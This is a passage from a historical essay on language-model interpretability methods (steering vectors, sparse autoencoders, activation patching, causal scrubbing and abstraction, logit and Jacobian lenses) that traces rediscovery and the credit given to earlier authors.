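Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues published a second survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, in the same month, February 2025. They build mainly on Zou's paper and call its reading method foundational. They also discuss word vectors, probes and concept activation vectors, a method from computer vision. Both teams present their survey as the first on the subject. The surveys came out so close together that neither team could easily have known about the other, so this looks like simultaneous discovery.

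*An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a LessWrong post, is the most explicit about priority. It credits Turner's team with being the first to extract vectors for concepts from activations and steer a language model with them, and describes Zou's paper as a "seminal follow-up". It mentions Subramani's work but sets it apart because it aimed to produce an exact sentence. Subramani and colleagues also used their vectors to change sentiment, however, which makes the distinction less clear.

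Some recent papers trace the history further back. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) begins with Dathathri and then cites Subramani and Turner together. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) treats the extraction of steering vectors from pretrained models as an early foundation that Zou and Turner later "formalized". That word overstates their contribution, because Subramani's method was already precise enough to run. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Turner for activation engineering and Zou for representation engineering, which it gives as another name for the same thing. Three papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the older work is still cited.

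Turner's and Zou's prominence also has an innocent explanation. People tend to cite the method they use, and subtracting the activations for two prompts is much easier than running a new search for every sentence. A researcher who uses Turner's method should cite Turner, regardless of what Subramani did earlier. But Subramani's work goes uncredited when the same researcher also says that steering began in 2023.

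Researchers have not settled on a single name for this work. Subramani's team was using "steering vector" in 2022, and it is still the term for v. Turner's post introduced "activation engineering" for the wider practice, and Zou's paper introduced "representation engineering". Wehner and colleagues chose "representation engineering" because it also covers methods that control a model's representations by changing its weights. "Steering" on its own has become ambiguous, so *When is Your LLM Steerable?* specifies that it means changes to activations, since other researchers use the word for writing better prompts. Readers looking for the 2020 work would need to search for "controlled text generation", which is what Dathathri and colleagues called their subject.

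## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train a probe or build a steering vector must choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of candidate directions at once, and they work out afterwards what each one represents. For most of 2024, many people treated it as the main tool of mechanistic interpretability. The method rests on an idea called superposition, which Stephen Casper listed in 2023 as one of the ideas the safety community had reinvented.

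### Three concepts in two dimensions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and are then called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition.

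Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to keep track of three concepts: Paris, cricket and tax. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can space three evenly, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

When a text mentions only Paris, the activation is h = d₁ = (1, 0), and its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, since the text has nothing to do with cricket or tax. If the next step turns negative numbers into zero (a rule called ReLU), the scores become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When Paris and cricket appear together, h = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the scores after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each concept gets half the score it would get alone. When all three concepts appear, the directions cancel out, so the activation and all three scores are zero, the same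 as if none had appeared.

The arrangement therefore helps only if concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears independently in a tenth of all texts, the average squared error, summed over the three concepts, is 0.0165. A network that stored two concepts perfectly and always output 0.1 for the third would have an error of 0.09, more than five times as much. If each concept appeared in half of all texts, the overlapping arrangement would be worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25.

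Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on artificial data. The networks computed x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of W are the concepts' directions. When five concepts often appeared together, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important. When the concepts were rarer, networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

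### Finding the directions again

If a real network does store concepts this way, researchers see only the activations and have to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that they train for this purpose. In the version Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation h into a longer list f, with one entry for each candidate concept, or feature. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild h by adding up the columns of W_d, one direction per feature, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

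‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second is the sum of the entries of f multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, and it encourages the autoencoder to use few features. The researchers also have to keep the decoder's directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the second term by making the entries of f tiny and the directions enormous.

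The three-concept example shows why the penalty matters. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the activation (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both reconstructions are perfect, but only the first gives the right answer, that the text is about Paris. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. However, the penalty also leads the autoencoder to understate how strongly each concept is present, because using 0.95d₁ gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, which total slightly less than 0.1. Some later designs avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their size.

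### Coloured shapes and word meanings

All of these ingredients predate 2022. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways a group of on-off neurons could represent coloured shapes. For four colours and four shapes, the group could have sixteen neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each colour and each shape. Four neurons would also be enough if each combination had its own on-off pattern, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers.

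Neuroscientists had tended to put such codes on a single scale from "local" to "distributed". In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on Anthropic's site, Olah (2023) argued that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes save neurons in two different ways. The eight-neuron code describes an object by its parts, which Olah called composition. The four-neuron code uses superposition, and as a result it cannot represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. Olah claimed no novelty and asked readers to point out anyone who had drawn the distinction before. Under the tests for rediscovery, Thorpe had described the possibility of superposition, and Elhage and colleagues showed that trained networks can develop it without anyone designing the code.

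The mathematics for undoing superposition also came from neuroscience. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that the brain's first visual area represents an image with a few active elements from a set larger than the image's number of dimensions. Neuroscientists call this sparse coding, and computer scientists call it dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually think of the neurons as the sparse code for an image, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code underlying the neurons' activity.

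Language researchers were using both superposition and sparse autoencoders by the late 2010s. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "bank", is a superposition of vectors for its separate meanings. Casper and Anthropic's team agree that this is the earliest use they know of the term for concepts inside a neural network. In a paper for a 2018 conference, Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. They adapted a design from Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, adding penalties on activity and capping each feature at 1. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a twelve-layer transformer. Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding, was a co-author, and the work came a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* recommended the method.

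### Was it only entanglement?

Chris Olah's group had been writing about neurons that respond to unrelated things since 2017, and used the words "polysemantic" and "superposition" in *Zoom In* (2020). Casper complained that the established word was "entanglement". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described entangled representations in 2012, and by 2022 the literature on disentangling them was large enough to warrant its own survey. *Zoom In* mentioned the subject but cited none of that literature. Casper conceded that most of the papers on entanglement were about autoencoders, but he didn't see why that should matter. He thought two groups were now working on the same problem under different names and might stay isolated from each other as a result.

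*Toy Models of Superposition* treats earlier work much better, as Casper acknowledged. Elhage and colleagues write near the beginning that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Their related-work section covers Arora, disentanglement, sparse coding, theories of how brains encode information, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. After publication, the team added further connections that readers sent in.

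They also explain why they consider disentanglement a different problem. Disentanglement researchers typically train a model, for example to generate images, and want each coordinate of its internal code to control one important factor, such as lighting or rotation. They usually expect a small number of factors, whereas superposition concerns a very large number of rare ones.

Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons might represent two concepts with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each neuron responds to both concepts, so the representation is entangled and both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes would give each concept its own neuron. With three concepts in two dimensions, the concepts are in superposition, and no rotation can give each one its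 own neuron.

Bricken and colleagues encountered this when they tried to train models without superposition. They explain their failure with an example of a single on-off neuron and four concepts. Only one concept can occur at a time, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two unrelated concepts.

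Casper was right about "polysemantic", which renamed something close to entanglement in individual neurons, and right that the 2017 and 2020 articles should have cited the literature on entanglement. "Superposition", by contrast, names a narrower hypothesis about why neurons become polysemantic, and Arora had already used the word in much the same sense.

Casper made a related complaint about an activation function that Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make neurons more interpretable by having them compete. He wrote that competition between neighbouring neurons was an old idea and that even AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had used a form of it. Anthropic's paper had said little about such work. A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the function seemed to make some neurons clearer while making others less clear.

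### Autumn 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the suggestion, using a sparse autoencoder in an interim report they posted on the Alignment Forum. Two teams then got the method to work on language models and published within about three weeks of each other. One was a small group of mostly independent researchers, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and the other was Bricken's team at Anthropic.

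| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public from | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Where | Preprint, then the ICLR 2024 conference | Anthropic's website |
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models | A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features | Half to eight times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on 4,096 |

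Cunningham's team could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics card. To measure whether the features made sense, they used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it, then a second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for the digit 5. On average, the features scored clearly higher than single neurons, random directions and the directions that older statistical methods found. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

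They also reported how much the autoencoder missed. Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Anthropic's team spent more effort on individual features. They examined one for Arabic script and several for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. That difference would be hard to explain if the features were only artefacts of one training run.

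Both teams named their sources. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on Sharkey's report, that Yun's approach was similar, and that the problem was equivalent to the one Olshausen and Field had studied. Bricken and colleagues called Cunningham's work a "parallel investigation by our colleagues" and were pleased that the findings agreed. They wrote that Sharkey's group deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. Cunningham's preprint came out first and doesn't cite Bricken's article.

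This is the clearest simultaneous discovery in the field, but the teams were connected. Both started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, Cunningham's group had been posting interim results, and Bricken and colleagues thank several members of that group in their acknowledgements. Merton's explanation fits well. Once Anthropic had publicly described the problem and named a tool for it, somebody was likely to try the tool soon.

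More surprisingly, the article by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which had no outside review, covered the older NLP literature better than Cunningham's preprint of a paper bound for a conference. Cunningham's preprint cites neither Arora nor Subramanian. Bricken and colleagues cite both, along with several other studies of word vectors, and note that Subramanian had used a sparse autoencoder. They present their work as part of a longer tradition that includes these studies, and describe their own autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's.

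Later papers cite Cunningham's paper as either "Cunningham et al., 2023" or "Huben et al., 2024", because the 2024 conference version has the same title but lists Huben first. Anyone who counts citations under only one name will undercount them. Bricken's article has no second version, so it doesn't have this problem.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to AxBench

In May 2024 Anthropic reported training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When the team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into all its answers. OpenAI published its own large autoencoders, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection for its Gemma 2 models. Training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, later estimated that repeating the training would cost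 between $210,000 and $350,000.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cautioned in October 2024 that the method still assumed concepts are directions, with only a few active at a time. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration also included no comparison with a prompt, although anyone can make a chatbot talk about the bridge by asking it to.

Wu, Arora, Potts and others at Stanford made the comparison in *AXBENCH* (January 2025). They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The team then tested every method on two tasks. Detection required distinguishing new texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. Steering required making Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

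A language model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For steering methods, the team chose the strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models. A detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

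| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Reading method from *Representation Engineering* | 0.712 | 0.127 |
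| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own list of labels. At detection, they also did much worse than a classifier that only counts words. The test partly explains that result, since a language model told to write about a concept tends to use telltale words, which counting picks up. The linear probe, which language researchers had been using since 2016, was among the best methods at detection and close to the worst at steering.

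Wu and colleagues attributed part of the autoencoders' poor performance to their feature labels. Another language model had written the labels, which tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The detection scores support this explanation. Choosing a feature with the training examples instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature usually existed but had the wrong label. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering.

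Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view in March 2025, when it published its own negative results. In trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, it found that ordinary linear probes worked better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially for kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team, which had produced Gemma Scope the year before, made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December it announced its wider move to "pragmatic" interpretability. Anthropic had meanwhile shifted much of its attention to transcoders. A transcoder is also sparse, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, so it approximates a step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs a single activation.

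### The argument in 2026

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen at the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that the autoencoders had better features than their labels suggested, so they replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in a post and found the tag that this frequency predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

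Steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench on several forums, though still below prompting. On the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, the features scored nearly as high as prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, they got the same low scores as Wu and colleagues. Removing the filter for influence on the output made little difference, although Jørgensen and Hansen had half expected to need it, since a feature that merely correlates with a topic might have no effect on the text.

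This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the best features can do. But the new scores aren't directly comparable with the LoRA score, because they come from tags that already matched a feature well, while the LoRA score comes from Wu's 500 concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, so they may be easier. The new pipeline also loses some of the method's original appeal, since it needs a labelled dataset to find out what the features mean. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

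Aryaman Arora, who co-wrote AxBench, asked on Twitter whether anyone had ever had a diss track written about their paper. Potts, his adviser, answered in June with a rap song that insults sparse autoencoders in the first verse and Stanford's own causal methods in the second. His long notes to the lyrics contain a serious critique.

Potts mainly objects that the autoencoder's loss doesn't single out one correct set of features. In the three-concept example, a dictionary could contain the Paris direction twice and use each copy at half strength. The reconstruction and the penalty would be the same as with one copy, so the loss can't be used to tell whether the network has one Paris feature or two. Bricken and colleagues had seen something comparable when their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 and their dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one for base64 that encodes readable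 text. They interpreted the extra features as finer detail that the network actually represents. But some of the splitting may come from the size of the dictionary, and Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported at ICLR 2026 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

Potts also thinks that researchers trade accuracy for readability without a principled way to choose between them. The harder they push for sparsity, the more meaningful the features look and the worse the reconstruction gets. They adjust the settings until they see the kind of feature they expected, which brings human supervision into a method advertised as unsupervised. Finally, a language model describes the features, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that its descriptions are faithful.

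Potts has a stake in this because he develops rival methods, but he criticizes those nearly as strongly. He concedes that powerful causal methods can find apparent structure even in random networks. In August 2024 he called the rush towards sparse autoencoders premature, and he also thinks the field dropped them just as hastily. By his account, most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to agree with them.

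Researchers are still working on the method, now including some outside the mechanistic community. Jørgensen and Hansen took their filter for influential features from a 2025 paper co-written by Yonatan Belinkov, who had criticised *Representation Engineering* for neglecting earlier research. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which appeared in November, cites a paper on controlling language models from the main ACL conference of 2025.

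In his notes, Potts singles out Subramanian's work on word vectors and writes that such early contributions "deserve much more credit than they have gotten". AxBench, which Potts co-wrote, cites nothing from before 2024 in its paragraph on sparse autoencoders.

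## Activation patching and causal tests

Activation patching is a common way to test whether a model uses a pattern found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Researchers copy an activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda names activation patching as one of his two favourite techniques but credits it to the wrong paper.

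### Patching one pair of prompts

Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". A researcher wants to know where the model keeps track of the city. Here is the procedure, with invented numbers:

1. The researcher runs the model on the Paris prompt (the clean run) and saves every activation. The model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. The metric is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", and it comes to 4.
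2. The researcher runs the model on the Rome prompt (the corrupted run). The metric is −5.
3. The researcher runs the Rome prompt again, but replaces one activation, say layer 6 at the first word, with the one saved from the Paris prompt. The rest of the network continues from there, and the metric comes to 1.

The patching score is the metric after patching minus the metric before it, so 1 − (−5) = 6. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 9, so patching this activation restores two-thirds of the difference. If the same patch at the word "the" raises the metric only to −4.9, its score is 0.1, and little information about the city passes through that point. The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and word.

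Patching finds only what differs between the two runs. Both prompts ask for a country, so patching between them can't show how the model arrives at a country rather than some other kind of answer.

### Vig, Geiger and Meng

Nanda describes activation patching as "a technique introduced in the ROME paper", which is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). The paper presents ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a fact in a model's weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out in a footnote that two other groups had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020.

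In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed mediation analysis from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. The method separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Vig's team treated neurons and attention heads inside GPT-2 as intermediate steps, like the aspirin in this example.

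Given the prompt "The nurse said that", for example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find out how much of this effect passed through a particular neuron, the team kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man". In a separate test on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

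In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how BERT handles "not". Children who are holding flowers are holding plants, but "not" reverses the inference, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. A BERT model with ordinary training got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently because it ignored the word. After extra training on negated examples, it got 90.0% of new negated examples right.

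Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the retrained model followed a simple procedure of working out how the two nouns are related and reversing the answer if there is a "not". Probes could read the relation between the nouns at almost every one of 36 places in the network, so they didn't reveal where the model used it. The team therefore chose one place, the only one they searched thoroughly, and copied its activation between every pair of examples, making about seven million swaps. If the model followed the procedure, a swap should change the answer exactly when the two examples had different noun relations. The largest group they found in which every swap behaved this way contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. That is far more than chance would produce, but small enough to explain the "partially" in the paper's title.

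Two years later, Meng and colleagues asked where GPT-2 stores facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, rather than using a second prompt, then restored one activation at a time. They called this causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. They had expected strong effects just before the answer, but the effect at the name was a new finding. When they then edited the weights of individual layers, the edits worked best in about the same place. This shows that those layers can control the answer, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model stores the fact there.

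| | What the researchers replace | Where the new value comes from | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Neurons or attention heads | A run with one word changed | Ratio of two probabilities |
| Geiger and colleagues | One layer's activation at one word | A run on another example | The model's answer |
| Meng and colleagues | One layer's activation at one word, or part of it | The run without noise | Probability of the right answer |

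All three groups performed the same basic operation, and Vig and Meng worked on versions of the same model. Meng and colleagues adapted earlier work and gave Vig due credit for showing that mediation analysis suits the problem. They also use the terms of mediation analysis for their own scores. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's and Meng's papers. Meng and colleagues don't cite Geiger, however, and they write that causal tracing "introduces paired interventions" for measuring the effects of individual hidden states, which a hurried reader could take as a claim to patching in general.

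### How a guide passes on credit

Anyone who followed Nanda's reference to the ROME paper would have found Vig cited within a few pages. But people use a guide partly to avoid reading all the papers, and one LessWrong reader thanked Nanda for saving a great deal of time. A glossary entry usually has room for one line on a method's origin, and it is natural to name the paper whose version readers are likely to try. The guide recommends the demonstration notebook that came with the ROME paper.

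Merton worried that someone who passes on an idea can get the credit for inventing it. Here the guide gave that credit to Meng, who had named a predecessor. Counting the references in Meng's paper would not reveal the problem, because the omission is in the guide.

Nanda's guide lists activation patching as a mechanistic technique but puts ROME under "Non-MI Techniques", along with probing and saliency maps. Nanda warns that this part is outside his main expertise and probably contains errors. Saphra and Wiegreffe use ROME's placement to show how hard it had become to separate mechanistic work from other interpretability research. The label may also have given students less reason to read the ROME paper, which could have corrected the attribution.

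Vig worked at a company, the Palo Alto Research Center, during the 2020 study, while Meng was at MIT. The wrong attribution gave a university researcher credit for work led by someone in industry, so the researchers' employers don't explain the error.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Patching one activation at a time shows which parts of a network matter, but it doesn't test a complete account of what those parts compute. Geiger's group developed its 2020 experiment into a method for testing such accounts, called causal abstraction. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group worked out the theory in papers from 2021 and 2022, building on Beckers and Halpern's 2019 proposals. Jacob Andreas, who later joked about reinventing probing, used the method with two colleagues in 2021 to look for representations of meaning in language models.

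In December 2022, the safety non-profit Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a related test, on the Alignment Forum. *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the test with a network that reads three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C doesn't matter.

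If this hypothesis is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) a researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows and measures whether the network still performs as well. Redwood Research prefers activations from real inputs to zeros, because setting a component to zero tests whether the network can do without it, while the hypothesis is only that C carries no relevant information.

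Causal abstraction allows the same replacements, as well as some that should change the answer. Of the first two numbers in (5, 1, 7), only the 5 is greater than 3, so copying A's activation from (2, 0, 9) should turn "true" into "false".

The difference between causal scrubbing and causal abstraction matters when the data are limited. Suppose that in every available input the first two numbers are either both greater than 3 or both not. "First or second" and "first and second" then always give the same answer. Causal scrubbing can't separate them, because it only combines results from A and B that already occur together in some input. With causal abstraction, a researcher can separate them by copying A's activation from (1, 2, 9) into the run on (5, 6, 7). The answer should stay "true" under "or" but become "false" under "and".

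Causal scrubbing has a different advantage because it randomises everything the hypothesis leaves out, so performance should drop if any of it matters. Geiger's team swapped one activation in 2020 and left the rest of BERT unchanged, so unexamined components could still contribute. However, the team checked the answer for each swap, while Redwood originally reported an average, which can hide errors. If scrubbing raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5 on one input and lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5 on another, the average stays at 1. Redwood's researchers later began looking at individual inputs as well.

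Stephen Casper included causal scrubbing in his complaint about reinvention, though he found it exciting as a way to test hypotheses. But some people found their hypotheses by searching for parts of a network they could scrub away without harming its performance, and he regarded this as a form of network compression. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues made random, untrained networks perform a task just by deleting weights. So a part of a network that does something in isolation may not do it in the full network.

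A commenter on Casper's post pointed out the link to causal abstraction, describing work by Geiger, Icard and Potts as closely related. The commenter thought safety researchers weren't engaging with that work deeply and suggested that this might be another rediscovery, but hadn't looked closely.

Geiger's group and Redwood both swap activations between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and Geiger's group did it first. The two groups differ in the other swaps they make, so they can catch different false hypotheses. "Rediscovery" is therefore too strong a word for Redwood's method as a whole. The overlap was a good reason for Redwood to discuss causal abstraction, but it can't show whether Redwood's researchers knew of the earlier papers.

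Geiger (2025) later described both in the language of causal abstraction in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, using a framework that also covers activation patching, causal tracing, mediation analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. Zou had similarly treated probing as a branch of representation engineering, but causal abstraction is at least older than causal scrubbing. A shared framework also lets researchers compare the assumptions behind each method, regardless of who named it.

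### Gradients come back

Patching becomes expensive when there are many activations to test. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so testing every neuron at each word of a five-word prompt would take more than 184,000 runs. Researchers can estimate all the scores at once with a gradient:

score ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∇m.

Here ∇m is the gradient of the metric m with respect to the activation h, computed on the corrupted run. The estimate needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Researchers call this method attribution patching.

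Attribution patching is closely related to saliency maps, which also use gradients. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic" to get away from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that gradient-based attribution has become part of the mechanistic toolbox again, citing a 2023 piece by Nanda and a 2024 paper by Kramár and colleagues. About a year earlier, Nanda had listed saliency maps and integrated gradients, a 2017 refinement, among the non-mechanistic techniques.

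The gradient estimate can fail. Suppose the metric is zero until a neuron's activation reaches 1, and then rises by 1 for each further unit. The activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. Real patching gives a score of 2. But a small change at an activation of 0 has no effect, so the gradient and the estimated score are both zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient between 0 and 3. The average is two-thirds, which multiplied by the change of 3 gives the correct score of 2.

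Meng and colleagues compared integrated gradients with causal tracing and found that integrated gradients were very sensitive to local details but less informative about the overall route from the subject's name to the answer. Attribution patching lets researchers estimate every score with little compute, then check the most important ones by actual patching, a safeguard that the early saliency maps lacked. The technique adapts an older method, and the earlier objections to gradients are still worth reading.

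### Working together since 2024

Vig's team brought causal mediation analysis to language models, and it has since become a way of organising the whole field. One survey of mechanistic interpretability sorts studies by the kind of mediator they examine, such as single neurons, combinations of neurons or full activations. It also traces the field's history back to backpropagation, long before the Circuits articles. This causal framing is partly a proposal for how researchers should see their work, since Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic papers rarely mentioned causality.

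People from the two communities have also begun to work together more. Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger both helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop. In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several non-profits and universities. The authors included Geiger, Nanda, Casper and David Bau, who had led the ROME paper with Meng.

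## Invited commentary and replication in place of peer review

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its language models have something like a "global workspace", a structure that some neuroscientists think makes human thoughts conscious. It published the article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), on the Transformer Circuits site without journal review, but showed drafts to outside experts and published three invited commentaries. Others, uninvited, criticised the work or tried to replicate it. The case tests how well a lab can arrange checks of its own work and, because the article's main method has several clear forerunners, whether earlier authors get credit.

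### Three lenses

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers at each word's position, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by an output matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a 2020 LessWrong post, nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to activations in the middle layers, as if the model had to answer early. This is the logit lens:

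logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens fails if a middle layer uses different directions from the last layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output matrix maps the first to "spider" and the second to "carpet". A middle layer stores "spider" in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. In a text about spiders, the middle activation is (0, 1), so the logit lens outputs "carpet".

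In 2023 Nora Belrose, Jacob Steinhardt and others published the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues think the readings match that output too closely. In their example, the model answers a question by going from "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens reads "red" from 38% of the way through the network and never ranks "Mars" first. The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but before 58% it produces fragments such as "vah".

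Gurnee and colleagues wanted to see the intermediate steps, so they used derivatives. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

Each entry of the matrix J shows how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the middle layer rises slightly. The team averages these changes over 1,000 texts and over effects at the current and all later positions, so the lens also picks up words the model may say later. In the spider example, J swaps the two numbers back, so the reading is "spider". If the layers already use the same directions, J leaves h unchanged and the result is the logit lens.

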